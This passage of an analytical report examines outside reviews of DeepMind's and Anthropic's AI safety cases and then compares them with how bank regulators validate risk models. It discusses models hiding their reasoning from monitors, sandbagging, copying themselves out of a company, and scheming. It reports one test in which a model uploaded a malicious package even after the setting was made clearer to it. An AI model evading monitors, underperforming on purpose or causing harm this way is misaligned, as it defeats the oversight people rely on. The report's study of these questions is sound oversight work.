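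### The premise about human employees

DeepMind's claim about stealth also depended on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If that were true, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found no worked examples, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind observed that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. They called this an intuitive analogy.

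The reviewers also found counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone who was allowed to make a change made a bad one, and it got past the usual checks without stealth.

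The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and a scheming model would still have to make its harmful change look innocent. But getting one bad change approved may take much less skill than deceiving colleagues for months. DeepMind could perhaps repair the premise by excluding uses in which a single change can reach millions of computers, but it would have to add the missing description of the model's setting.

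DeepMind drew broader conclusions than its test results supported. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They judged the situational awareness tests the same way. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and several of the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than their number suggested. The reviewers doubted that any set of tests could, on its own, justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works.

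DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons its safety case might fail, but said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers asked for better reasons to accept this argument about what a model could do. They also asked for more procedure and for evidence of how the company worked, because regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices never accept product tests alone.

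The reviewers praised DeepMind for choosing a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims were good. They also found the evaluations thoughtful and commended DeepMind for publishing them. DeepMind's public justification was more open than most companies' about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and not to DeepMind in particular.

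DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers judged what may have been a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. Some criticisms concern rules of the reviewers' preferred notation, which DeepMind had no duty to follow. But the missing definition and the weak premise would matter under any method. The reviewers also warn that a safety case does not ensure that the people responsible understand the risks, and they advise future reviewers to look directly for evidence of that understanding.

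### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic publishes its safety arguments in risk reports, in which it assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and gives reasons for its rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of each round of reports so far.

| Anthropic's argument | Anthropic's rating | METR's judgement | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed that the risk was low | Unredacted report, internal documents, staff interviews |
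| February 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Evidence generally clear, more analysis needed in places | Unredacted report and other materials |
| February 2026: automated research | Very low | Report did not adequately support the rating | Some non-public materials |
| August 2026: misalignment | Low | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Internal report only |
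| August 2026: automated research | Low | Agreed, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Private report and extensive internal data |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. It considers nine ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company and operating on its own.

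Three general claims supported the low rating, two about the model's capabilities and one about its goals. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

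For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, its own internal review, and samples of data from its earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. METR fully agreed with the claim about unreliability and mostly agreed with the other two claims.

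METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about reasoning that the model does not write down. Models like Opus 4 can write out steps before answering, and Anthropic argued that it would be hard for a model to keep a harmful plan out of that text. METR thought this might be true of elaborate plans but not of simple ones. In its view, Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, and thought the model was too limited to do much damage in any case.

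METR found other weak steps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had treated the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick with hidden instructions as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a capable model can be gullible. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little from sandbagging, because people would then trust it with less work. METR replied that such a model might sandbag to mislead researchers about the trend in abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

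METR also complained that Anthropic did not clearly say which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. A company that cannot identify this evidence may have collected many results without knowing which ones its safety argument depends on.

METR's review led Anthropic to improve the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some of that information.

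### The reports of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved the report in some places.

METR was more critical of a different argument from February, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. Anthropic had based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who knew the model well but worked for the company being reviewed. Sixteen people are also too few to show much about a rare or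 uneven ability.

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. In the report, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, METR responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but rejected much of its argument. The reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to safeguards or to training meant to give the models the right aims. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected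 a higher risk.

According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), METR thought the benchmark Anthropic used to measure covert abilities was a poor stand-in for the abilities that mattered. Anthropic had also argued that unknown, severe misalignment appearing only in certain situations was unlikely. METR pointed to incidents that fitted this description, which cast doubt on the whole line of reasoning. The reviewers of both companies' arguments also thought the companies trusted monitoring and human oversight too much.

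Anthropic itself has published evidence that this kind of misalignment occurs. In one security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August report's argument about automated research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

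### Why arguments from inability expire

DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments both relied heavily on what their models could not do. This kind of argument requires little understanding of a model's motives. Suppose the chance that a model causes a particular catastrophe is *a* × *m* × *s*, where *a* is the chance that it has the necessary abilities, *m* is the chance that it would try if it had them, and *s* is the chance that nothing would stop it. If tests show that *a* is at most 1%, the risk is also at most 1%, even if the company knows nothing about *m* or *s*.

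If Larch's successor almost certainly has the abilities, *a* is close to 1, and the company has to show that *m* × *s* is at most 1% to keep the risk at 1%. If its safeguards would stop nine attempts in ten, *s* is 0.1 and *m* can be at most 10%. The company then needs good evidence about what the model is inclined to do, which tests don't provide when the model may recognise them. It may have learned nothing new about its models' motives since the previous release, when it didn't need this evidence.

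Anthropic's arguments have moved in this direction. In the 2025 pilot, it could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks in general. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists eight main claims about misalignment, and none is that broad. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from other kinds. The company acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that the models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If METR is right that limited ability is still the main reason the risk is low, the claims about motives do not yet provide the support Anthropic will need from them later.

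A developer can estimate how long an argument from inability will last. Suppose Larch can reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person *L* hours, that causing a catastrophe would require completing tasks that take *T* hours, and that *L* doubles every *d* months. The argument then lasts *d* × log₂(*T*/*L*) months. If *L* is half an hour, *T* is eight hours and *d* is four months, *L* must double four times to reach *T*, so the argument lasts 16 months.

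If the evaluators underestimate *L* by a factor of four, the company has already lost two of the four doublings and has eight months left. Such errors are easy to make. In the pilot, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but METR thought Opus 4 might reliably do many software tasks that took an hour or more if it had very expensive supporting software, such as a program that ran the model a thousand times and took the most common answer. *T* is even less certain, because nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind.

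The formula also assumes steady growth. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind was trying to build some of the abilities whose absence made its model safe. They wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. By November 2026, METR's researchers were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. This leaves a developer with less time and makes the remaining time harder to estimate.

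An argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm can be a good one as long as the model remains unable, and it is often better than anything a company can offer about the model's motives. A regulator could accept such an argument for Larch for six months, require new tests whenever the company adds tools or training, and ask the company now what argument it plans to use when this one fails.

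### What reviewers could see and publish

METR's access varied greatly between reviews. For the pilot, it could question staff and ask follow-up questions. For the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. During Anthropic's review, METR reworded some passages and improved the method of an experiment, but did not change its conclusions.

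The September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, half the period that Europe's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators, and tested it on five tasks. METR sought evidence about AI research and did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Readers who saw only that an outside group had evaluated Opus 5.5 before release might have assumed the review was much broader.

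Closer reviews take longer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent two months on a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, according to 春夏冬. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings but did not publish its review until July, five months after the report's date. METR's October review appeared more than three months after the date the August report describes. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. If an argument from inability holds for only a year or so, such delays use up much of that time.

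Redactions can hide a reviewer's best evidence from the public. In the 2025 pilot, the redactions were small, and METR thought they protected security and commercial secrets without concealing much of public value. By November 2026, METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

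In its public August report, Anthropic said its research had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That is only 1.5% below 2, a difference much too small to matter when the evidence has several plausible readings. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a limit that Anthropic had not reached.

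In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore have to rely on judgement, which other researchers cannot improve on without seeing the evidence behind it. Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, since details that speed up other developers could increase the danger, but each redaction leaves the public relying more on trust in the reviewer.

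Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR also states on its website that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access to models and free use of them.

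METR's record counts against part of this criticism. It published its finding that Anthropic had not supported its February rating, and later said much the same about the case for ruling out misalignment. The ties may still have softened its judgements in ways outsiders cannot detect. METR has also acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game a review. Gyges is right about authority, since METR could criticise the February argument but had no power over what Anthropic did with the model.

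Anthropic has since given METR more access. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes. It can still demand the removal of information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly what access it received.

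Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Employee-like access should help, and should make it harder for a company to present a weak argument as a strong one. Anthropic's model for this arrangement is banking, where supervisors keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But access cannot give evaluators knowledge that the company lacks. Even after METR had seen the redacted evidence on research speed, both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

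## How bank regulators test whether a model is understood

Bank examiners, whom Anthropic took as its example, have long had to judge whether a company understands something it has built. In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a trading desk could lose in a day. Many models involve no AI, and some are a single equation, but a bank can still rely on one that nobody there understands. American regulators have published advice on checking models since at least 2000.

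### Validating a loan model

A bank might build a model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on a loan within a year, using the firm's sales, debts, payment history and industry. For 15 years, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, was the main American statement of how to check such a model. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance divided this checking, called validation, into three parts.

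Conceptual soundness means that a model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. The validator asks why the bank chose each variable, what research supports the choice, and how the model compares with alternatives. If the loan records all come from years of economic growth, the bank has to explain why the model should work in a recession. The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. If a firm's estimated chance of default jumps from 2% to 9% when its sales fall by 1%, the model is probably unstable. Testing extreme inputs helps show where the model stops working.

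Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 firms a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. If firms defaulted independently, the total would fall between roughly 170 and 230 in 95% of years, so 300 defaults would be far too many. But a recession hits many firms at once, so a bad year doesn't prove the model is bad. The agencies wanted the bank to find out whether the model had left out something important, had the wrong form, or was off only by chance. To do that, the bank has to explain why the estimate differed from the outcome, because the number of defaults alone is not enough to tell.

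Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits its use as customers, products and markets change. If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the bank probably needs to revise it. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, or comparing the model's estimates with those of another model or an outside source. The agencies warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

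These checks achieve little if the bank can ignore them. The agencies' guiding principle was therefore "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers need competence, influence and the right incentives. A validator whose bonus depends on how many loans the bank makes, for example, has poor incentives. An examiner can judge validators' influence by looking for cases where the bank changed or restricted a model because they objected.

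If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly limit its use until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject the model if they could not be. As written, this is a test of understanding, because complete paperwork is not enough if the model's design makes no sense. However, the person who rejects the model works for the bank. The examiner mostly judges whether that person really challenged the model, and can easily end up just counting validation reports, as the auditors of military safety cases did.

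### The American rewrite of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but the agencies changed what a bank can offer as evidence of conceptual soundness. They now say that using interpretability measures or benchmarking may be "more practical" for some models than evaluating the theory behind them.

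Interpretability measures help validators assess machine-learning models, which often have no theory to evaluate. Suppose a bank replaces its loan equation with a model that combines a thousand small decision rules. An interpretability measure could estimate how much each input contributed to a firm's score. If the model relied heavily on the firm's postcode, a validator could ask whether that made sense.

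Benchmarking is much weaker evidence of understanding, because two models trained on the same years of easy credit can give similar results and both be wrong about a recession. In 2011 the agencies treated benchmarking as a supplement to the review of a model's design. A bank can now cite it as part of that review, though the agencies still expect critical analysis of how the model was developed.

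They also weakened the guidance's authority. It contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. Examiners can still act against a violation of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models badly. But an examiner who finds that a bank cannot explain its loan model now has to argue that this makes the bank unsafe, whereas before, the examiner could criticize the bank simply for lacking an explanation.

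The agencies had a reasonable motive for revising the 2011 guidance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered it too prescriptive and, in important places, unclear. When staff have to document harmless spreadsheets, they have less time for the models that decide thousands of loans. The new guidance excludes simple arithmetic and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, says one of the main changes is clearer advice on matching the amount of checking to a model's importance. Banks can use this freedom to examine their most important models more closely, but if they examine all their models less instead, examiners will have fewer ways to object.

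### Generative AI in American banks

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published with the guidance, promised that the agencies would ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of such systems, but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

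The OCC has since acted alone, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November as a framework for examiners reviewing banks' generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, taken from an executive order, and does not imply that the systems outperform people. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

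In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank could apply stricter controls where a system's failure could have worse consequences, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), how easily people can explain a system is one of several factors a bank may consider when classifying its risk. Banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do.

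Suppose the bank uses Larch to help decide which small businesses get loans. SR 26-2 applies to the old loan equation, which the bank understands far better, but not to Larch. The bank must still obey lending law, which requires it to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. When a bank buys an ordinary model, the agencies expect it to learn about the model's design and development data even if the vendor keeps the code secret. If the bank asks the vendor about Larch, it might find that the vendor doesn't know either.

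The Federal Reserve and two other leading American regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). How much examiners can do about a poor answer is disputed. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism because those limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

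### Britain's version

British regulators have kept a firmer and broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises lenders, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and cover banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
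|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that calculate capital with their own models |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exclusion |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval | Depends on the model's risk tier |
| Who answers for the whole system | Board and senior management | Whoever the bank assigns | A named senior manager |
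| If a bank falls short | Examiners often treated the text as binding | No criticism for that alone | The bank must have a plan to correct it |

The Bank of England says the British principles apply to all models "regardless of technology". Its definition of a model includes those whose outputs are not numbers, so it could cover Larch when it writes an assessment of a borrower.

The Bank of England defines a model's interpretability as how easily someone can predict what it will do, and its explainability as how far someone can understand its workings in non-technical terms. A model that is hard to predict or explain can receive a higher risk rating, which brings closer and more frequent checks. Banks may still use models that are hard to explain, but they should treat the difficulty as a risk.

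The regulator also expects a bank's board to challenge the outputs of the most important models and to understand their limits, the conditions in which they work, and what would happen if they failed. An examiner could test this by asking a director when the loan model would stop being reliable. Documentation should be detailed enough for an independent expert to work out how a model operates and reproduce its results. A bank that follows the principles therefore has to show its understanding to several people, although the regulator does not routinely collect the bank's own assessment of its compliance.

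### Counting the bad days

Banks have a strong reason to prefer models that show low risk. Regulators require each bank to fund part of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier banks need more capital. Since the 1990s, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has let large banks calculate some of their requirements using their own models. If a model understates risk, the bank can hold less capital, which saves it money until the losses occur.

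In 1996, the committee introduced a simple check for trading models called backtesting. A bank's model estimates value at risk (VaR), the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the model is correct, losses should exceed VaR about 2.5 times over 250 trading days, roughly a year. The committee puts the model in the green zone if losses exceed VaR 0 to 4 times in that period, yellow if 5 to 9 times, and red if 10 or more.

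If losses exceed the VaR figure each day with probability *p*, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceedances in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days from 250. Adding up these probabilities for the values of *k* in each zone gives this table.

| True chance of an exceedance each day | Expected in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
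|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a correct model) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. The committee could catch more bad models by allowing fewer exceedances, but it would then penalise more good ones, which already miss green 11% of the time. More data would reduce both errors, since a limit of 14 exceedances over 1,000 days would pass about 92% of correct models and only about 10% of models that were wrong by a factor of two. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank may hold quite different investments by then.

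The count also doesn't show how large the losses are or how close together they occur. A bank that loses ten times its VaR figure in one day records one exceedance, as does a bank that loses slightly more than the figure. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to check for clusters of exceedances and to test other points in the range of predicted losses. Four exceedances in one week suggest that a model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

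In the yellow zone, a regulator normally raises the bank's capital requirement, and the 1996 rules put the burden on the bank to prove that its model is sound. The bank can argue, for instance, that markets moved in a way no reasonable model would have predicted, or that traders changed their positions during the day. The regulator should treat a faulty model more severely than either of these explanations. In the red zone, the regulator presumes that the model is at fault. This seems a sensible way to use such a weak test, since the regulator asks for reasons before judging an ambiguous result.

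### Do the model's own factors explain the results?

A model can have the right number of exceedances for the wrong reasons. Suppose a desk trades one company's bonds, and its risk model includes general interest rates but nothing about the company. If the model also exaggerates how much interest rates move, the two mistakes could cancel out, and the model would pass the backtest until the company got into trouble.

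The Basel Committee's 2019 trading rules include a test aimed at this problem, called profit-and-loss attribution. Each day, the bank keeps the previous day's positions fixed and calculates their gain or loss twice, first with the trading desk's full pricing system and then with only the factors and formulas in the risk model. For the bond desk, the two results would differ whenever the company was in the news.

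The bank compares the results over 250 days using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two methods agree on the order of the days, from worst to best. If *d* is the difference between a day's two ranks, and no days tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of days. It equals 1 if the orders match exactly and is close to 0 if they are unrelated.

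The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how much the distributions of the two sets of gains and losses differ. For every amount, it compares the share of days on which each method gave that amount or less. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, so 0 means the distributions are identical.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Result for the desk |
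|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | It can use its own model |
| Amber | Any other combination | | It can use its own model but needs extra capital |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | It must use the regulator's standard formula |

The two statistics catch different faults. A risk model that showed exactly half of every gain and loss would rank the days perfectly, giving a Spearman correlation of 1. But if the desk's results followed a bell curve, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, which would put the model in the red zone. A model that produced gains and losses of the right sizes on the wrong days would do well on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but fail the Spearman test.

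Attribution comes closer to testing understanding than backtesting does, because the bank has to name the factors that drive its results and show that they do. But it compares the risk model with the bank's own pricing system. If both misprice a bond in the same way, their results will still match. Most of the 250 days will also be ordinary, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

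The 2019 rules also test whether a bank has enough data. To model a factor in the normal way, the bank generally needs either 100 real prices for it in a year, or 24 spread out so that every 90-day period has at least four. Otherwise it must hold capital against a severe scenario for that factor, even if it believes it understands, say, a rarely traded bond perfectly well. The committee's standards apply only where national authorities adopt them, and both the EU and Britain have postponed the 2019 trading rules.

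### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office in London had built positions so large that other traders called the man responsible "the London Whale". SR 11-7 was less than a year old when the trouble began, and JPMorgan had a separate group for reviewing models.

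In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The office was back under its limit without selling anything, and it then made the positions much larger.

JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found that staff ran the new model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data from one to another by hand. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. One spreadsheet also miscalculated how much prices had moved, because it divided the change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average.

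The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every calculated movement. If a value rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought this probably halved the model's estimate of market volatility and so lowered the VaR.

JPMorgan's reviewers had approved the model despite knowing about some of the operational problems, and had accepted a promise to automate the spreadsheets. The backtesting they saw compared the model with actual results on only some of the trading days in a two-month period. Losses should exceed a correct model's estimate on about 1% of days, so even a correct model would probably have had no exceedances in so short a test. The task force found evidence that the reviewers hurried because the office wanted the new model quickly.

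The record would have shown that the required review, test and approval had all taken place. Somebody still needed to ask why the measured risk had halved when the positions had not shrunk. The office said the old model had overstated the risk, which a reviewer could have tested by recalculating a few days by hand. In SR 11-7's terms, the reviewers may have had the competence to find the mistake but too little influence to insist on the time to look for it. According to the Senate report, the OCC received routine notice of both the broken limit and the new model and asked no questions about either.

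Better outcomes analysis might not have helped either, because the outcomes were unreliable. Traders had hidden losses by valuing their positions too favourably, and JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. In May the bank went back to the old model, which put the office's average VaR for the quarter at $129 million instead of the $67 million first published.

### German banks and their own loan models

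In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German business lending to find out whether such mistakes were part of a general pattern. From 2007, German banks could calculate the capital they needed for loans with standard formulas or with their own models, once the regulator had approved each one. When a bank used its own model, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default helped set the capital requirement, so a lower estimate meant less capital.

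Banks that chose to use their own models switched their loans to them one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose estimated risk affected how much capital it had to hold and others whose estimated risk did not. The researchers used the Bundesbank's register of large loans to compare the estimates for both groups with the borrowers' later defaults. Because they compared loans within the same bank and year, differences between banks or between years could not explain any gap between the two groups.

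Where banks' estimates determined capital, they understated default rates by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On a billion euros of equally sized loans, that would mean €5 million to €10 million more in default than the bank had predicted. These loans had lower estimated risk than the loans still under the standard formulas, but borrowers defaulted on them more often. Banks that stood to save more capital understated the risk by more.

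The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their lending staff recognised the danger. The banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move first, so differences between the loans could explain some of the gap. Those differences less easily explain why the interest rates followed the real risk while the figures given to the regulator did not.

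JPMorgan's reviewers failed to understand a model. The German banks apparently understood their borrowers but reported something different to the regulator, which a test of understanding does not prevent. The Basel Committee later limited how much banks can gain by doing this. Once its 2017 reforms fully apply, a bank's own models cannot reduce its total measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

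### What an AI regulator could borrow

A trading desk produces a result every day, and a one-year loan shows within a year whether the borrower defaulted. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low, as with disasters on oil platforms. A bank also always finds out about its losses eventually, but a regulator might never learn that Larch had helped somebody plan an attack.

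The American agencies faced a mild form of this problem in 2011 with models that forecast many years ahead. They told banks to add "early warning" measures over shorter periods, but said these did not replace backtesting. An AI company could predict how often Larch will commit minor violations, such as using a password it was not given, and compare the prediction with its records. The regulator would still need a reason to think that minor violations and catastrophes have the same causes. A model concealing a dangerous aim might take particular care to avoid minor violations.

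A reviewer could also make a more demanding comparison, modeled on profit-and-loss attribution. The company might claim that Larch's rate of unsafe answers depends on the language, the length of the conversation and the tools available. The reviewer could then check how much of the variation in real use those factors explain. If Larch behaved very differently in two groups of conversations that the company considered alike, the company would have missed something that affects Larch's behavior, even if it had predicted the overall rate exactly.

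Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of the bank test to apply to AI. A bank's validator can explain why falling sales should make a business more likely to default, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects Larch's behaviour. They can also use the alternatives in SR 26-2, but with the same weaknesses. For example, finding that Larch behaves like last year's model is reassuring only if the company understood that model.

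Effective challenge doesn't require a theory of neural networks, so an AI regulator could adopt it now. The regulator could require Larch's maker to have an internal team that can stop a release and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and could ask for examples of releases the team delayed. Unlike METR, JPMorgan's reviewers had the power to restrict a model, but they approved the new one under pressure from colleagues in a hurry. Larch's maker would put its team under similar pressure if it were about to release the model ahead of a rival.

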